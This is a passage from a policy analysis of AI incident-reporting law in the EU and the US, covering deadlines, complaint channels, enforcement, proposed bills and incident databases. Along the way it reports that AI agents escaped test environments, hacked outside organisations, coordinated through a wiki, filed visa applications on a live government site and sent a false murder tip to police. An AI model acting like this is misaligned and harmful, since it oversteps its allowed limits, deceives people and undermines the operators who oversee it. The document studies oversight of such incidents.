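A provider that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 55. It can use other suitable methods to show that it complies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Any dispute would be about what "undue delay" means. If a non-signatory took twelve days to report a cyberattack, the AI Office could point out that signatories have five. The company could reply that the five-day limit never bound it and that it needed the time to establish what had happened. It would probably need a good explanation, since its competitors manage with less time.

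Signing the Code is also not a complete defence. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, states in its introduction that the codes do not create a presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act.

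The Commission has published a form for these reports. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the form's approach with data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. Neither the Code nor the Commission treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage companies to report, but it does not stop the AI Office from using a report's contents in an investigation. The firm also says it would expect the form to have a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

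### Reports about high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to finished high-risk systems rather than the models inside them. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, as well as AI that serves a safety function in some regulated products. The provider must report an incident to the authority of the country where it occurred.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, roughly a violation that harms consumers in several countries. The first report may be incomplete.

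These time limits resemble the Code's but start earlier. Under Article 73, time runs from awareness of the incident, whereas under the Code it runs from awareness that the model was involved, so a slow investigation into what caused the harm does not extend the Article 73 deadline. Time can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, learns of the incident. If a bank discovers on 1 June that its credit-scoring software has been rejecting everyone from certain districts, the software company's 15 days may start then, even if the bank doesn't tell the company until 9 June.

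The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, because a hurried repair could destroy evidence.

Article 73 also requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The measures come from EU product safety law, which is mainly concerned with removing seriously dangerous products from the market, so an authority could still decide that a minor case needs no order. Even so, this duty is stronger than the American states' obligation to "review" a report. Article 55 places no comparable duty on the AI Office, which has no legal deadline for responding to a report about a frontier model.

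### The unfinished guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft does not cover reports about general-purpose models under Article 55, and it aims to match the OECD's reporting framework where possible (European Commission, 2025).

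The draft narrows the duty to report violations of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that providers would have to report only significant, large-scale interference, such as when a recruitment tool discriminates or a biometric system often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. Authorities would not receive a report about every disputed decision, but a provider would not have to report one unfairly rejected applicant, even if the same fault might later affect thousands.

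A submission described in Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one failure. Serious harm can also come from several systems interacting, or from many small events that add up. The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 has made this criticism much more persuasive, because the agents responsible worked as a group.

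It is unclear whether the European Commission has finished the guidance. The Commission listed it among documents still in preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and later accounts of the reporting rules don't mention a final version. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but relying on its exceptions would be unwise.

### Did the Omnibus postpone Article 73?

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, less than a week before most of the Act was due to apply. It postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 73 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amended text seems to leave almost nobody with anything to report under it until 2 December 2027.

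The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. That test will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until the relevant date, a provider can argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk, so a duty on "providers of high-risk AI systems" does not apply to it.

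Providers of systems on sale today do not yet have to report incidents under Article 73. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless. This amendment largely defeats a fair argument that an authority could make for applying Article 73 now, which is that everyone can already read the test and see which systems will meet it, and that legislators chose which sections to postpone and left Article 73 out.

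The exemption can outlast the postponement. Suppose two companies sell nearly identical hiring tools. One tool goes on the market in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. In March 2028, both are found to have rejected thousands of qualified women. The company with the newer tool must report this within 15 days. The other company need not report it unless it has significantly changed its tool's design since 2 December 2027, and it can sell the old tool to new customers without losing the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

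No court has ruled on this reading, and a cautious provider might report anyway. But the date of 2 August 2026 that many summaries give for Article 73 does not mean that authorities now receive these reports.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. A frontier developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model would send both its Article 55 and Article 73 reports to the AI Office.

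The delay does not affect Article 55. It has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, so for now its duty is the only one of the two that matters much in practice.

### Complaints from the public

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). Article 85 does not require the authority to investigate a particular complaint or to reply.

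The AI Office has an online tool for complaints about the systems it supervises, which would normally include a frontier developer's own chatbot. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complainants need no professional connection to the company, so consumers and campaign groups can use the tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the process. Complainants must identify themselves, describe the incident and name the country where it happened. They can write in any official EU language and will receive a reference number. The AI Office reviews the complaint confidentially and may forward it to a national authority.

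This offers complainants more than California's law, which doesn't guarantee that a member of the public who files a report will get a reference number or that anyone will read the report. But the tool excludes complaints about the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55, so people can't use it to allege that a developer concealed a serious incident involving its model. They can use it to allege that a chatbot hid the fact that it was an AI, or that it generated sexual images of a real person without consent, which an EU ban covers from 2 December 2026.

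The AI Office may investigate after a complaint but does not have to. But if a national authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the AI Office must explain within four months whether it will act. A person with good evidence might therefore do better to persuade a national authority to make the request, although the reply would go to that authority, which does not have to share it with the complainant.

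### Channels for companies, experts and insiders

Article 89 lets a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on another company's model, complain to the European Commission about the model's provider. These complaints can cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including incident reporting. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the complainant must sign a form, show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, give its reasons and email the form. The Commission issues a reference number and promises to examine the information, but it does not accept anonymous complaints.

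The firm that built the pharmacy's chatbot could use this channel, but the pharmacy's customer could not. Hugging Face could use it against OpenAI only if it ran a product built on OpenAI's models, because being the victim of an attack does not qualify a company to complain. Many qualifying companies depend on the provider for their business, which may make them reluctant to sign a complaint against it.

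Article 90 also lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons, but it does not need to show that anyone has been hurt or that the provider has broken a rule, so the alert is the best EU route for a serious near miss. Members of the public cannot send an alert and have no right under the Act to put a case before the panel, though a researcher could write to one of its members informally. The Commission may investigate after an alert but is not obliged to.

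Insiders can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. They can remain anonymous, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can track their report and answer questions. Unlike the public tool, the whistleblower tool accepts reports about general-purpose models.

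Article 87 extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that whistleblowers would have no legal protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, so an outside tester hired by a developer should be protected, but an independent researcher with no working relationship to the developer probably is not.

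The protection may also be limited outside Europe. EU countries implement the directive through their own laws, which an engineer employed in San Francisco could find hard to use against an American employer. The Code offers only weak protection to someone about to lose a job, because it is voluntary and mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

The directive requires national authorities that receive whistleblower reports to acknowledge them within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. It is less clear whether the AI Office has to meet those deadlines. The experts who drafted the Code recommended that the office's whistleblower channel offer the same rights as national ones, including response times. The secure inbox allows the office to reply but does not guarantee that it will.

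| Route | Who can use it | Can it cover an incident with a frontier model? | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a national authority (Article 85) | Anyone | Only as a breach of the rules on AI systems | Take it into account |
| AI Office complaints tool (Article 85) | Anyone | Only as a breach of the rules on AI systems | Take it into account; issues a reference number in practice |
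| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build on the model | Yes, as a breach by the model's provider | No duty to open a case; the Commission promises to examine it |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Yes, without alleging a breach | Nothing specific; the Commission may investigate |
| Whistleblower tool (Article 87) | People with a professional connection | Yes, as an infringement | Feedback is possible, but a deadline is uncertain |

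### An injury without an infringement

A complaint alleges that someone broke the law, whereas an incident report describes an event. Suppose a frontier developer's own chatbot tells a user in Lisbon to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and the user ends up in hospital. The chatbot is not sold as a medical device, identifies itself as an AI, and has not engaged in any of the Act's prohibited practices. The user has been seriously harmed but has no obvious infringement to complain about.

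For the developer, the same event is probably a serious incident because its model led directly to serious harm to a person's health. If the developer signed the Code, it has 15 days to report after learning of the model's involvement. It is not entirely clear how severe an incident has to be, but the definition requires harm to only one person. The injured user has no channel designed for reporting the event to the AI Office.

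If the user writes to the developer and the developer does nothing, the developer may have infringed Article 55, which requires a report. The user still cannot use the public tool, which excludes Article 55, and would have trouble finding out that no report existed because the AI Office keeps these reports confidential.

Careful outside researchers face the same problem. Four researchers studied the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used to pass messages, and attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI reported the episode to the Commission. The researchers had evidence that a regulator would want, but no EU form was meant for people in their position, and they published their findings on a website.

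Outsiders can still send information to the AI Office without a form, and the Office can question a developer on its own initiative. A well-documented email or a newspaper article may lead to an investigation sooner than a formal complaint. But the Office might not record an email as an incident, and it cannot count events that people had no way to report. A simple form that let people describe an event without naming a broken rule would solve most of this problem.

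### Fines and the first investigations

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules started to apply. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Such a fine would be large enough to affect even a frontier developer's decision about whether to report.

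According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, providers of high-risk systems risk a fine of the same size for failing to report, and authorities can also restrict or withdraw a system. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argued that an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a single fine.

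On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, and developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety and security. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum. This power, which Cal OES lacks, makes the AI Office much less dependent on what developers choose to put in their reports.

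The requests soon went to the companies behind that summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office has asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

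The companies had also told the Commission about the hacks before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A private briefing is useful but need not contain everything the Code requires in a formal report. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

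The investigations also depend on the scope of the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts the break-ins outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and neither company planned for its agents to attack real organisations.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, though future incidents may not be. The Code also strengthens the AI Office's case, because it commits signatories to reporting incidents throughout a model's life and counts versions with few or no safeguards as the same model. A developer that removes the safeguards from a model it already sells in the EU, and then loses control of it in a test, would struggle to claim that the model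 was not yet on the market. The exemption is a stronger defence for a prototype that the developer has never sold and does not intend to sell.

By mid-October, the only known enforcement was requests for information, and no fine had been announced for failing to report an incident. The AI Office's case against OpenAI or Anthropic could settle whether the exemption covers a test that harms someone outside the laboratory. If the exemption does cover such a test, a developer could lose control of its most capable model before release, damage another company's systems, and have no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office.

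## The United States government: voluntary disclosure and a proposed duty

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken during testing. One model had filed visa applications on the State Department's live website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, all 20 were incomplete and the department processed none of them.

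Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the murder. In the tip, which Ghaffary quotes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

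Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of those 81 days, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last nine.

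The police had the tip in their website's records from the first day, marked as spam. If they had known that an AI sent it, they could have reported it more than eleven weeks before Anthropic contacted them. But people also send vague, anonymous tips, and nothing in the quoted text identified the sender as an AI. The police would also have had no obvious agency to report it to. California's portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents from anyone, but a false tip marked as spam is not such an incident.

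Anthropic wrote that the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. It also warned that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more powerful, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

### The task force's demand

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, responded on the day Anthropic published its report. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) The unit's leaders announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the announcement did not say how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties companies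 might face.

The demand applies to all AI companies, but the task force did not define an incident. A company could take the word to mean every case of an agent straying from its task, or only the cases that affect somebody else. The task force also did not specify whether "immediately" means after the incident or after the company discovers it, so a company that took 72 days to notice a false police tip could still claim to have reported it immediately.

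The task force based its demand on national security and on a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, and cited no statute. Three weeks earlier, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) had explained that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. One of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But without a statute or contract behind the demand, the government would struggle to penalise a company simply for staying silent.

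At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a process for AI companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. That process could supply the missing definition and deadline.

The memorandum is presumably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. It does not seem to have added a specific reporting duty. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might discover an incident that a company missed, but none of these deadlines is for reporting incidents to the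 government.

### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October three federal agencies issued more precise, though voluntary, instructions. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents.

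The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on a task, or the operator's means of overseeing it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys malicious commands hidden in a web page.

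A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This category includes events at an earlier stage than near misses under laws that require harm for an event to count as an incident. If an agent escapes from a test and does no damage, such a law would treat the escape as a near miss at most, but the federal agencies would treat it as a full incident.

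An event can be both a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment without instructions and breaks into another company | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator did not authorise | Yes | Not necessarily |
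| An agent steals data because an attacker's hidden command directs it to | No | Yes |
| Staff find and close an unintended route to the internet just before an agent uses it | Probably a near miss | Possibly |
| A chatbot tells a pharmacy customer to take ten times the right dose | Probably not | No |

Hoefer considers the visa applications a likely control incident and not a conventional cyber intrusion, because the model crossed from a practice task into a live government process without hacking anything. They might also be a cybersecurity incident, since the federal definition includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, and filing false applications could well be either.

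The police tip is harder to classify because Anthropic had not expressly told Claude not to submit forms. Its instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, so a company could argue that Claude stayed within its task. The better view is that a test of web browsing implicitly rules out giving false evidence to murder investigators. Whether the action was "significant" is a separate question, and the agencies have left severity scoring to future work.

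The agencies also describe control incidents slightly differently across documents. The NSA's press release (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, which could exclude an escape that staff contained inside the company. The joint document's fuller definition expressly includes events with no outside effect, so companies should follow that one.

### Who can use the federal channels

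National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the last three practices, which are about reporting. A company should first notify the parties its agent affected, including those whose systems the agent only passed through to reach the final target. It should then meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. After that, the agencies invite it to share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also inform the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

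The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies do not appear to have created any form for users, victims or independent researchers. Another of the practices is for companies to set up channels for reports from affected third parties, so outsiders have to go through the developer, and a victim who does not know which company's agent was responsible has nowhere to report.

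A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this approach in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government health portal. Mitiga has a commercial interest in worrying potential victims. The practices do tell developers to give victims timelines and transcripts, but victims still depend on the developer noticing the incident first.

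An organisation that suffers a cyberattack can report it directly to CISA without signing in, or by email, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, but anyone else who reports voluntarily gets some protection against disclosure of the report, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

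CISA updated its form in November to use a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques, which helps analysts connect attacks that seem unrelated. This could help a company like Hugging Face, which knew that someone had broken in but not whose AI was responsible. It would have helped the Philadelphia police much less, because nobody had broken into their systems.

Broader channels are still being planned. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The summary does not limit the programme to developers, so outsiders might be able to contribute. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a separate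 part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, which could cover cases like the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose.

### Duties that already exist

Some federal rules written for other purposes can require a company to disclose an AI incident. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so it now has this duty.

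The securities rule is a poor substitute for incident reporting. The four-day period starts only when the company itself decides that an incident is material. An incident can also seriously harm a victim without mattering much to investors. If a false tip from an AI agent led the police to arrest an innocent person, for example, a company of Anthropic's size could reasonably conclude that the event was not material to its finances.

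Merken and Scarcella list other partial duties. All 50 states require companies to notify people about certain breaches of personal data, and federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if the test exposed no personal data and harmed no investors or consumers.

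A broader cybersecurity duty is close to taking effect. Under a 2022 law, critical infrastructure companies will generally have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. If an AI agent attacked a power company, the duty to report would fall on the power company, which might not know that an AI was involved. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents within 72 hours, but only security incidents.

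### Representative Moran's bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed an AI-specific federal reporting duty. According to GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), he introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* states that its purpose is to require "certain artificial intelligence model developers" to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

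The Commerce Department would consult developers, academics and security experts, then decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The state laws instead use a fixed threshold of computing power. A capability test could cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train, but developers would not know whether they had to report until the department had decided. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might not be capable enough to qualify.

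Moran's announcement, which the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, carried, lists the events that developers would have to report:

- a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
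- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

The bill would require a developer to report stolen weights even if the thief had not yet used them, whereas the three state laws require a death or injury first. It also covers some dangers before any event has happened, such as a model's ability to attack a power grid. But Moran's announcement already describes AI systems as capable of accelerating their own development, so every leading model might be reportable on that ground from the first day. The Commerce Department would need to set its thresholds carefully to avoid many routine filings.

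The developer would have seven days from discovery to file a first report and could add to it later. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would then have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees within 48 hours. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that a model has been resisting shutdown in a way that seriously threatens public safety. Its report would be due by 8 March. If the developer files that day and the 48 hours run from the filing, the department would have to notify the leaders and chairs by 10 March. None of the state laws requires individual reports to be sent to legislators by a deadline.

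According to PolicyRisk, an online tracker of legislation, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce investigate, issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a developer that filed 30 days late could owe up to $60 million. The subpoena power may be as important as the fines, because it would let the department demand a company's records when it suspected that a report was missing or incomplete.

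The bill also tries to make companies less afraid of reporting. If a developer created materials only to prepare a report, nobody could use them as evidence against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The protection seems narrow. It would cover an engineer's explanation written for the Commerce Department, but probably not the activity logs behind it, which the company created for other reasons. The conflict between learning from reports and punishing companies for them would therefore remain.

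Moran's announcement and PolicyRisk's summary describe no way for the public to report incidents. A victim or researcher could still write to the Commerce Department, and the department could use its powers to follow up, but the bill does not appear to require the department to read such letters.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. The House does not appear to have voted on the bill.

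### One national rule or several state rules

A different House proposal is the main threat to the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws on how companies develop AI models. It would also have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

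The pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, would therefore have a good chance of surviving.

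The bill would probably preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would "federalize" them. The draft's wording might leave some room for argument, because it concerns what a developer does before release, while the state laws also require reports of incidents after release. A state could probably keep a form for the public to report incidents, since the form does not regulate developers. But it would have little power to act on those reports if it could no longer require anything of developers.

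Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. In July, Obernolte introduced the bill on catastrophic risk, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review. In September, he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bills could be recombined for a House vote in December. The Senate would also have to agree.

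Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the draft, argues that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete with China and would do little for consumers. So far only three states have incident reporting laws, and their definitions are nearly the same. The stronger argument for a national rule is that incidents cross state lines. For example, a California company's model misled police in Pennsylvania, which is not one of the three states. A federal office could collect reports from the whole country, compare them with intelligence about foreign hackers and warn possible victims everywhere.

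The argument for state rules is mostly about timing and experience. California's duty is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's are about to begin. Congress has been much slower. Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow", and Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the legislation, said in September that he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor. States have also improved on one another's work. New York set a shorter deadline, for example, and Illinois added audits. A single federal law could adopt their best ideas, but it would also stop states from testing new ones for at least three years.

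These arguments support a national duty better than they support removing the state duties now. Congress could set a federal minimum and let states ask for more, though this would create some duplicate paperwork. If it prefers to override the states, it could delay the pre-emption until a federal reporting system is ready. A pre-emption clause can take effect on the day the president signs it, while a new reporting system needs forms, staff and probably regulations. Without a delay, developers could spend months with no duty to report a critical safety incident to any American government.

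## What public reports have contributed, in AI and in older safety fields

If developers had no duty to report, governments would learn about most AI incidents from people outside the companies. Some of those people have been building a public record for years, though in 2024 CSET found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public. The two collections that now dominate the research are the AI Incident Database, where human editors check every case, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, where language models do nearly all the sorting.

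### The AI Incident Database

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes. The model was aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so the whole industry can learn from them. The database held just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on its front page was number 1828. The true total is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when two entries describe the same event. In May 2026, McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* gave the number of source documents behind the entries.

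Anyone can submit a case to the database through a web form, but the submission must be an already public document, usually a news article. If a chatbot told a pharmacy customer to take ten times the right dose, the customer would first have to publish an account or persuade a journalist to report it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most submitters had sent in only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. Members of the public therefore contribute mainly by pointing out what someone else has published.

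Some of those documents come directly from the people involved. Of the five latest reports on the front page in mid-November, only one was a news story, and the others were notices from a research organisation, a medical association, a Japanese city and a university's medical school. All four institutions have a website and staff to write a notice.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules the editors follow. An editor enters the document, searches for an existing entry on the same event, and creates a new entry only if there is none. The event must be specific, and it must have caused or nearly caused harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI.

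A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a pharmacist catching a chatbot's wrong dose. It normally doesn't count if the chatbot's own safety filter blocked the answer, and a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually filed separately as an "issue".

The editors do not decide whether an allegation is true, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". An entry is good evidence that someone has publicly alleged a harm, but much weaker evidence of what caused the harm.

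### The OECD's monitor

The monitor takes all its cases from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model removes the events that seem unrelated to any harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model writes the summary and compares the new event with the ten most similar entries, to avoid recording it twice.

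On 3 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor accepts. Of the 17 newest entries that day, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings by politicians, regulators or commentators, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. Warnings may be worth recording, but it would be badly misleading to treat the total as a count of things that have gone wrong.

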